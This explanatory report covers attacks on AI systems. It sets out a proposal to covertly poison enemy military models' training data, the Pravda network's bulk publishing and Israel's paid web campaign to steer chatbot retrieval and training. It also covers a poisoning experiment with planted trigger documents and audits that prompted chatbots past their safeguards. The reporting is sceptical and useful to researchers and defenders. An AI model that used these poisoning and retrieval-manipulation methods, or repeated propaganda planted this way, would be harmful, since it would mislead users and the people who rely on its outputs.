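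Manufacturers claim in their sales material that some of these decoys imitate heat and radio signals. In 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted that a simple dummy would be enough against advanced algorithms. He said an inflatable F-35 fighter would fool nobody unless it also imitated the signature and daily routine of a real one.

### A proposal to poison enemy models

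Major Aaron Conti, an American military lawyer, has argued for going further and corrupting what an enemy's models learn. His article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) appeared on the Lieber Institute's West Point website about the law of war. He wrote it in a personal capacity while a graduate student at the Army's legal school, so the proposal is not US policy.

Conti wants the United States to tamper covertly with the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems before any war begins. A drone might then misidentify American vehicles, or a reconnaissance system might misread terrain. He argues that this costs the attacker little, while the defender must spend heavily on checking data. The tampering could also make commanders distrust their AI and return to slower human analysis. He thinks using an engineer who secretly works for the United States would be the method most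 likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest. He doesn't promise reliable results, since corrupted data may only make mistakes more likely and both countries are developing defences.

Conti proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis. It covers covert action, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. Such an operation needs a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. An intelligence agency could lead it, with technical help from the Department of Defense. Conti would also apply three principles from the law of armed conflict, although he doesn't consider them binding in peacetime. Under these principles, planners would select only systems tied to military objectives, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the advantage gained, and expect a concrete military benefit.

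He warns that rivals can do the same to the United States, which he considers especially vulnerable because its military and related users rely on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. A poisoned American model might misclassify friendly troops as enemies or hold back critical supplies. If a sabotaged foreign system kills civilians, its owner may blame the United States, particularly if investigators find signs of tampering.

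This last problem is harder to solve than the proposal suggests. Conti himself expects that an adversary may keep using a damaged system if it still destroys things. Even if planners corrupt only a purely military model, they can't control where its misdirected missiles land. Conti recommends tampering that takes effect only in narrowly defined military situations, but saboteurs could rarely test the enemy's finished model, so they would have little way of knowing whether the tampering stayed within those limits.

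Military systems increasingly mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains. Because others also use the commercial and public data, an attack meant only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation. Corrupted public data could also enter the attacker's own models.

### Live sensors or training data

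*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, distinguishes feeding a system misleading inputs during operations from corrupting its training data, two approaches that suit different attackers.

| | Deceiving live sensors | Corrupting training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control over what the sensor observes | A way into the data, its suppliers or the developer's staff |
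| Delay | Little or none | Until the enemy trains and fields the model, perhaps years |
| How long it may last | Until the enemy looks more closely or retrains | As long as the enemy uses the model or that data |
| Deniability | Little, and little needed | High if nobody traces the source |
| Whether the attacker can see the result | Often, because a strike on a decoy is visible | Rarely before a war, and perhaps never |
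| Danger to others | Mostly near the decoy | Anywhere the enemy uses the model |

An army in the field will usually do better with decoys than with corrupted training data, because it already controls how its own aircraft look and learns within days whether a dummy draws fire. Decoys still put people in danger. One placed beside a village draws missiles to the village, and the more convincing ones need soldiers nearby. Ukrainian teams, for example, stay near fake Patriots to move them and make them look occupied. Corrupting training data makes more sense for an intelligence service that can wait and wants to hide its involvement.

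Decoys can also corrupt training data. If analysts wrongly label some decoys as real weapons in pictures from the front, and the army retrains its model on those pictures, the errors enter that data. The fast retraining Moore wants therefore also needs careful labelling.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military model in service. The public evidence consists of experiments and warnings. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 planted documents could make the language models they tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger word. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade article promoting a defence conference, cites this result and notes that the Pentagon now offers commercial language models to its staff. Those models may offer a route for such an attack,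 but users would notice gibberish, and producing it is far from producing a believable false target. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attacker would keep quiet and the victim might never find out.

### How a false answer can reach a commander

An American mistake in 2026 shows that a wrong AI output can affect military planning even when no enemy is involved. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* both relay a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. According to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to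 turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the error. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The standard format probably made the claim more believable, because commanders are used to trusting documents that look like that.

A hostile state would have found it harder to cause this outcome deliberately. It would have had to guess which ship an analyst would ask about, plant false data that agreed with the classified intercepts or outweighed them, and rely on nobody checking. Still, the incident shows why a state might try, since an undetected falsehood could have set two nuclear powers against each other.

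Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that requiring a human to formally approve a strike offers less protection than it seems to. The software has already filtered the options that person sees, and people under time pressure tend to trust a single confident recommendation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend it to them, and would require a named individual to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting and a human to carefully review every target the system generates. These reviews would use up some of the time that the software saves.

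Suspicion alone could cause trouble between governments, because a state that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault may blame an enemy for an error in its own software. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI might affect trust, escalation and the ability to identify an attacker.

### Old deception with a new target

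Sceptics can point out that armies used decoys and disguises long before computers. Before the battle of El Alamein in 1942, British camouflage units built 500 dummy tanks and 150 dummy guns, and disguised 1,000 real tanks as lorries. The German command expected the main attack in the south, but it came in the north. On this view, the tyres at Engels-2 are simply camouflage, and it matters little whether they are meant to fool a person or a program.

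Research from before the current generation of systems supports part of this. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks designed to hide objects from an algorithm and found many of them infeasible in real operations, because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the system and an impractical way of delivering the attack. They pointed instead to tried methods that don't depend on fooling an algorithm. Evidence from Ukraine also supports the sceptics so far, since the documented successes involve cheap dummies fooling human observers.

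The main reason to think that deceiving military AI differs from deceiving people is that many machines can run the same model. Two analysts who look at the same photograph may disagree, and one may catch the other's mistake, but a hundred drones running the same model will tend to make the same mistake when they see the same thing. A trick that works on one drone may therefore work on the whole fleet. There was no equivalent at El Alamein, because Rommel's staff and the German tank crews each made their own judgments.

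The same trick may not fool every drone, because drones approach from different angles and in different light, and some carry other sensors that it doesn't affect. The operator can also send a correction to every copy of the model at once. How much the enemy gains from a shared error therefore depends on how long the operator takes to notice it and retrain the model, which could be a few days or the six months in Moore's example.

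## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbots

A chatbot with millions of users can repeat the same mistake to many of them, and anyone with a website can try to influence the text it uses. Since 2022, a group of sites called the Pravda network has republished pro-Kremlin material in enormous quantities, and many researchers believe its operators intend the material for machines. There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes repeat Russian falsehoods, but much less evidence that the Pravda network causes them to do so.

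### Millions of articles and few readers

The network takes its name from the Russian word for "truth" and is separate from the older Pravda.ru sites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it launched in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites for reliability, counted about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. About 40 are Russian-language sites for Ukrainian cities and regions, such as News-Kiev.ru. About 70 more are for European readers, in languages including Czech, Finnish and Irish, and others cover a single subject such as NATO or Donald Trump. All of them copy Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no original reporting, so one claim can appear on many apparently separate sites.

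Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer who once worked for a firm that built sites for Crimea's Russian-backed government. The European Union sanctioned him in July 2025, according to the Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* from Centrum.cz. Viginum's finding doesn't establish who pays TigerWeb.

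The figure most accounts give for the network's output in 2024, 3.6 million articles, is an estimate of a yearly rate. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, sampled the sites and found an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.7 million a year. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group put the rate at 3.6 million or more. It thought this was probably too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites. The rate may have changed since. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found more than 800,000 articles on the German-language site over three years, or about 730 a day, but an average of 100 a day in June 2026.

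Few people read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 monthly visitors for the English-language site Pravda-en.com and 1,006 for the NATO site, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each, and its X accounts averaged 23.

### Whether machines are the intended audience

Publishing 10,000 articles a day for so few people makes little sense unless the articles have some other use. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to influence language models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk so that models will repeat its claims or framing. Viginum had already found that the operators used search engine optimisation, which helps pages rank higher in search results and so makes a chatbot that searches the web more likely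 to find them. Bews reached a similar conclusion from the German articles, about 80% of which drew on Telegram channels.

This is an inference about intent, and other explanations fit some of the same facts. The network is older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so chatbots were almost certainly not its original target. Sites that want human visitors also use search engine optimisation. A contractor whose client rewards volume would also produce millions of unread pages.

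The network also reaches people indirectly, through Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Wikipedia contributors cited the network's pages. These citations can bring in material from RT and other sanctioned outlets without naming them. Some of the links were in Bashkir and Tatar, minority languages of Russia, which DFRLab took as a sign that the network also targeted a domestic audience. Since developers train models on Wikipedia, the same citation may influence both readers and chatbots.

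At a Moscow round table in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes propaganda in Russia, argued that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan is outside TigerWeb and has his own fake news sites, so his remark doesn't show what Shevchenko intended.

The clearest written plan comes from the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm that works for the Kremlin and has no established connection to the Pravda network. A leaked planning document from January 2026 describes a project aimed at Germany with 200,000 web pages. According to a Bloomberg story reprinted by Jewish World Review, the agency aimed to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. At least one Kremlin contractor has planned something very like LLM grooming, which makes the common view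 of the Pravda network more believable, though still unproven.

### Two routes into an answer

The network's material can reach an answer through retrieval or through training data, and each route needs different evidence.

If an answer links to one of the network's pages, that shows the chatbot retrieved the page, but not that the page changed the answer. To establish that, a researcher would have to ask the same question several times with the page available and several times with it blocked from the search results, because chatbots' answers vary. An answer without a link may still draw on the page, since some chatbots don't list every source they retrieve.

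Influence through training is harder to establish. A researcher would have to show that a developer collected a page from the network, that the page passed the developer's filters, and that the model answers differently because of it. Showing the last of these ideally requires comparing the model with one trained without the page, which few outsiders can afford to do. An easier but weaker test is to switch off web search and ask the model about a claim that appears only on the network's sites.

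Most of the published studies tested chatbots that could search the web, so they are mainly evidence about retrieval. But people often cite them as proof that Russia has corrupted the models themselves.

### How often chatbots repeated the claims

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, had never been available in Ukraine, but when NewsGuard asked why President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned it, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had.

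NewsGuard's figures support a narrower conclusion than its claim that the network had "infected" Western chatbots. The chatbots repeated false claims in 151 of the 450 answers (33.55%), but only 56 answers linked to false stories on the network's sites, so at least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of these may still have drawn on the network, since two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources. But the chatbots could also have found the claims in the state media and influencers' posts that the network copies. NewsGuard also wrote that the outputs of Western AI systems now incorporated 3.6 million of the network's articles, but the chatbots in its audit cited 92.

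A smaller audit seven weeks later gave a very different result. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used such a link to support a falsehood.

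The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that a few poor pages can dominate the search results. Three of their questions were on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these questions linked to the network. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its pages should also have turned up in answers to the questions on well-covered subjects.

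In their figures, Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never linked to the network. Its citations therefore give no evidence that the Pravda network misled it. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 links to the network, mostly in answers that rejected the claim or treated it with caution.

But data voids and LLM grooming can occur together, because the best way to influence chatbots with little effort is to publish on subjects that few other sources cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' aims, but it matters less for the result, because a network that copies everything will fill some voids by accident.

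A third study found even fewer links to the network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. It put 15 questions about the war, in five languages, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. ChatGPT, for instance, cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Only two links came from the Pravda network. ISD had too little access to data to assess whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale. According to Centrum.cz, NDR's small test found the network among the sources for 2 of 30 questions.

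### Sanctioned outlets and subjects with little coverage

European sanctions against Russian outlets don't reliably keep them out of chatbot answers. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and put them to five models in English, French and German, Nilsson-Julien reports for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. One narrative was the claim that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

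Of about 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the propaganda, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that a source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. The rates may therefore not match what ordinary users see.

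Carl Miller, one of the researchers, attributes the citations to technical details that make the foundation's pages look credible to AI systems. In *AI Manipulation*, he connects this to generative engine optimization (GEO), the shaping of web content so that chatbots cite or recommend it. Companies sell GEO as a marketing service, and Israel has paid for a campaign to shape chatbot answers. A critic in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but thinks Demos went too far in claiming that Russia had deliberately rigged the sites for AI models.

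The highest rates come from a study that deliberately looked for data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. In 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

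One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim GDI considers false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers, ranging from a denial to an unqualified statement that Russia had taken the village. A researcher who asks each question only once may therefore get a result that another attempt would reverse.

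GDI also ran a partial test of whether particular pages cause false answers. It blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched answers. The sites turned up in 30 cases without the block and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that blocking the Pravda network would leave the same falsehoods available from the sources it copies.

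### Why the rates differ

| Study | Answers that repeated or served a claim | Links to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 33.6% of 450 | In 56 answers (12.4%) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested in April 2025 | 5% of 416 | In 34 answers (8%) |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Counted sources only | Two links in 300 answers |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 16.6% of about 3,000 | Studied another outlet |
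| GDI, October 2026 | 70% and 71% of 128 per model | Studied Kremlin-aligned sites generally |

Much of the variation comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes the ban happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes-or-no answer. ISD measured the effect of wording directly and found Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A third of NewsGuard's questions were attempts to get chatbots to produce misinformation, so its overall rate doesn't describe what an ordinary user would get.

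The definition of repetition matters just as much. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In GDI's data, Claude repeated claims in 70% of its answers but presented them as true in only 28% of those, or about 20% of all its answers. The same change in definition lowers Mistral's rate from 71% to about 34%.

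The use of Russian state sources also varied by subject. In ISD's test, they appeared in nearly a quarter of answers about Ukrainian military recruitment but were rarest in answers about refugees. ISD suggests that data voids may explain part of this. It found only small differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but the differences may be larger in Russian. Centrum.cz describes a test in which the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked several chatbots seven questions. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and mostly refused to answer in English. It once replaced a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha with a refusal, which suggests censorship by its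 operator rather than the influence of planted web pages.

The effect of a test's date is harder to separate from other factors. After NewsGuard published its claims in March 2025, developers could correct their chatbots, and new fact-checks could fill the data voids. In November 2025 a researcher at an Australian university, writing for UTS (2025), tested two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called them false. But newer models aren't always better. In a limited comparison, Alyukov and colleagues found that Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers, while Grok-2 did so in none.

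None of these rates measures how often people receive false answers in practice, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in 10,000 concerns an obscure Russian claim and a chatbot repeats the claim in a third of those cases. Only one answer in 30,000 would repeat such a claim, but that would still be more than 33,000 in a billion answers. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would replace such guesses with real figures.

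### What an archive shows about a model

The best evidence on the training route comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training data. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site publishes a directory of its pages for web crawlers, which makes them easy to collect.

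Each monthly release of Common Crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release. That small share is less reassuring when the network supplies most of the pages on an obscure subject.

DFRLab then looked for signs that a model had learned such material. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that continues the text it is given and has not been further trained as a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an archived article and checked whether the model produced the rest. They couldn't usefully test the Pravda network this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are more recent.

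The researchers instead tested Meta's model with an RT article from January 2023 that falsely described American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model did not reproduce pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

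A page in an archive is therefore available for training, but a developer may never use it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose developers exclude the Pravda network's domains from training. DFRLab worries most about small developers who filter less carefully.

A language model that completes RT's article might still call the article's claim false when asked directly. DFRLab's method doesn't test this. To show that the pages affected a model's beliefs, or at least what it consistently asserts, researchers would need to ask it many differently worded questions with web search switched off and compare its answers with those of a similar model that wasn't trained on the pages.

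DFRLab writes that the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl will "almost certainly" skew chatbots' future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its evidence shows only that this could happen. It also cites an experiment with 250 planted documents, but that experiment didn't test whether a model would adopt a political claim.

Chance also affects whether propaganda gets into AI training data. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state propaganda, but the archived pages it checked were empty. Their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do.

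### What Moscow gains

A campaign that rarely works can still be worthwhile if it costs very little. TigerWeb's budget is unknown, but copying and automatically translating other people's articles is cheap. If each article cost one cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, 3.6 million articles a year would cost $36,000, a small fraction of the price of one Iskander missile. Penalties are also modest. Shevchenko faces EU sanctions, and chatbot companies can block his domains, but he can register new ones.

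In return, Moscow may get its claims into answers that sound neutral. Few Europeans seek out sanctioned Russian outlets, but those who ask a chatbot about the war may receive the same material without knowing its source. Even without endorsing the claims, a chatbot can help Moscow create doubt about what happened in Ukraine by presenting the facts as disputed. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that linked to the network but didn't support the false claim. Ten of them presented the matter as one of conflicting reports.

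In November 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Western search engines and generative models were biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture altogether. This complaint gives Russian officials a reason to pay for attempts to change the models' output, but it doesn't show that he ordered the Pravda network's attempt.

The people who run such campaigns have their own reasons to continue them. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes internal reports on operations connected to the Social Design Agency. One, on the pigs' heads that Serbian men left outside mosques around Paris in 2025, ends with a long list of news articles and a boast of wide coverage in world media. Another includes the claim that a false story about a flat in Dubai got more than 86 million views. A contractor that wants its budget renewed gains by reporting large effects,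 much as KGB officers in London gained by reporting signs of war, so its own figures are poor evidence of what it achieved.

Alarm abroad can benefit both the contractor and its client. According to a leaked message, one aim of these campaigns is to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and more campaigns around the world strengthen that image. A headline about Russia infecting the world's AI also strengthens it, without Moscow spending anything. UTS reports that Dougan has claimed his websites infected about 35% of all AI worldwide, a figure that is easy to quote even though it is hard to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerated fears of disinformation can reduce trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive policies.

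Researchers still have reason to publish their findings, because publicity has also made such campaigns harder to run. The developers of TildeOpen learned from published investigations which domains to exclude. The Social Design Agency planned to use a Wikipedia-style site to spread pro-Russian narratives in Armenia before the June 2026 election. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company had recently suspended. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the campaign had targeted, won decisively, but his victory can't show whether the sites changed any votes. The chatbot studies can't show this either, because they recorded only the systems' answers, not what users believed or did afterwards.

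## Israel's paid campaign to shape chatbot answers

Israel's aim is on the public record, whereas no published document sets out what the Pravda network is for. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, an American firm working for Israel, filed a contract with the US Department of Justice. One of the firm's tasks was to influence what chatbots tell Americans about Israel. Its head is Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 election campaign.

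### The "GPT framing" clause

Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, signed the contract on 27 August 2025, according to the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's (2025). Its direct client was the German branch of Havas Media, an advertising company that Israel had engaged for a nationwide US campaign against antisemitism. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, highlighted the unusual part of the deal, under which the firm would provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

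GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and here it seems to mean chatbots in general. Framing is the choice of which facts and terms to put first in an answer. An answer about the war in Gaza can open with the Palestinian civilians whom Israel has killed or with the Hamas attack that preceded the war, and both openings can be accurate. The firm promised web pages that would lead chatbots to frame their answers in Israel's favour.

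The clause doesn't specify how the pages would affect the chatbots' answers. Responsible Statecraft took it to mean that they would become training data. But Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, whose software the firm uses, described retrieval instead. He told Axios that nobody can really persuade an AI system directly, but a publisher can structure and source its pages so that the system is more likely to fetch them.

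Most of the contract was for reaching people directly rather than influencing chatbots. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the firm had to produce at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio pieces and texts a month, plus 5,000 variants, with 80% of the content meant for Generation Z. The firm also had to deliver 50 million paid views a month and work Israel's messages into the output of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. None of the reported numerical targets was for chatbot answers.

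### What the 46.5 million dollars covers

The first filing gave a value of $6 million, or $1.5 million a month for four months. In July 2026, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* put the total across three filings at $46.5 million.

| Filing | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | Four months of work, to the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | $9 million | A $6 million lump sum and a $3 million advertising budget |
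| June 2026 | $31.5 million | Seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, April to October 2026 |

The June amounts come from an invoice that Clock Tower X (2026) attached to its filing, which labels every payment "Digital Advertising". The December amount is less clear. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, read it as an increase from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the total $40.5 million. The higher total assumes that the $9 million was in addition to the first $6 million. A later disclosure supports this, because the two amounts add up to $15 million and the firm had reported receiving more than that by May 2026. Either way, not all of the total had been spent when Drop Site reported it, since $13.5 million was for August, September and October.

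Influencing chatbots probably accounts for a small part of the $46.5 million contract, since publishing a few hundred articles costs far less than months of advertising. Nobody outside the campaign can say exactly how much Israel has spent on it, because the reported payments don't separate out the cost of the websites. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traces $13 million that Clock Tower X passed to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire, whose software holds text-message conversations with Americans and sends them links to the campaign's videos and websites. Just under $5 million went to a Republican strategist's firm for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received more than $500,000 for advertisements, and a software developer received close to $500,000. News summaries have made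 it easy to read the whole sum as spending on chatbots. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), for example, mentions the $46.5 million and the websites but nothing else that the contract paid for.

Even the full $46.5 million is small compared with the $3.3 billion in military aid that the United States gives Israel each year. By the calculation for a single manipulation, the campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one year's aid by 1.4 percentage points. The penalty term is close to zero because the campaign is legal as long as the firm discloses it.

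### Eleven websites with few visitors

Clock Tower X has set up at least 11 websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Allyvia promotes Israel's alliance with the United States, Econora covers trade, Innovascope covers technology and Justorium covers law. Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Cognitura as a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit. Truth About Iran, a newer site, criticises Iran, with which Israel and the United States went to war in 2026.

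Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes the design process. Parscale's team built an imitation AI platform, tested whether it drew on the sites, and found that it was most likely to use pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. These are also the qualities of a good reference work, and they are useful to an advocate because a page can have all of them and still leave out important facts.

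Drop Site reports that most of the sites get a few hundred unique visitors a month. The video at the centre of Allyvia's home page had 364 views when Poulson looked at it. As with the Pravda network, the small audience suggests that the sites are meant for machines, but here the contract and Parscale's statements confirm it.

### What reporters found when they asked

Drop Site News asked Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, whether it is beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. The outlet reports that Perplexity answered with one word, "Yes", and listed Allyvia as its first source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) reports that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all drew on the network's sites in a further test, on technological cooperation between the two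 countries.

Other reporters did not find chatbots citing the sites. Axios asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

These results are compatible, because a few prompts can show that a chatbot cites the sites but not how often. Suppose a chatbot cites one of the sites in 5% of relevant answers. A reporter who asks five questions then has a 77% chance of seeing no citation, while one who asks 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The reporters also tested different chatbots on different dates.

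A citation alone doesn't prove that the campaign is working, though Drop Site's headline says it is. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, since many American officials and newspapers hold the same view. Even NoonPost, which is openly hostile to Israel, makes this reservation. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material but declined to share any data. Like the Kremlin's contractors, the firm has reason to report success, since its client judges it partly on "sentiment movement".

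The evidence that the campaign affected chatbots' training is weaker. Drop Site found 912 captures of the network's pages from January to June 2026 in Common Crawl, the public web archive, far fewer than DFRLab found there for the Pravda network. Paxpoint, a site about Israel's pursuit of peace, accounted for 220 of them. Drop Site also asked chatbots questions that did not appear to trigger a web search. It saw signs of the network's material in answers from Gemini and Copilot, but not from ChatGPT or Claude. Since users can't always see when a chatbot has searched the web, these signs don't prove that any model was trained on the sites.

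Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably in 2026, up from 53% a year earlier. The campaign didn't reverse this trend, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

### Parscale's defence and his critics

Parscale told the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," and pointed out that his firm had declared all of this in public filings. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims by Iran and by news outlets that had failed to check them. He said it was "ethical and critical" to make sure that search and AI systems contain accurate information. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows 16 submissions of campaign material from his firm in July 2026 alone.

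He also argues that the material corrects an imbalance, because his team believed that AI platforms were drawing mostly on anti-Israel information. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, found that Al Jazeera, which it describes as controlled by Qatar, was one of the top two sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on the conflict. Part of its evidence was ChatGPT's account of how often it had cited Al Jazeera in the past month, which is unreliable because a chatbot has no record of its answers to other people. Still, if one state's broadcaster is the source for many of the answers, another state would understandably want its own pages in the results. Unlike the campaign, though, Al Jazeera publishes under its own name for a large human audience.

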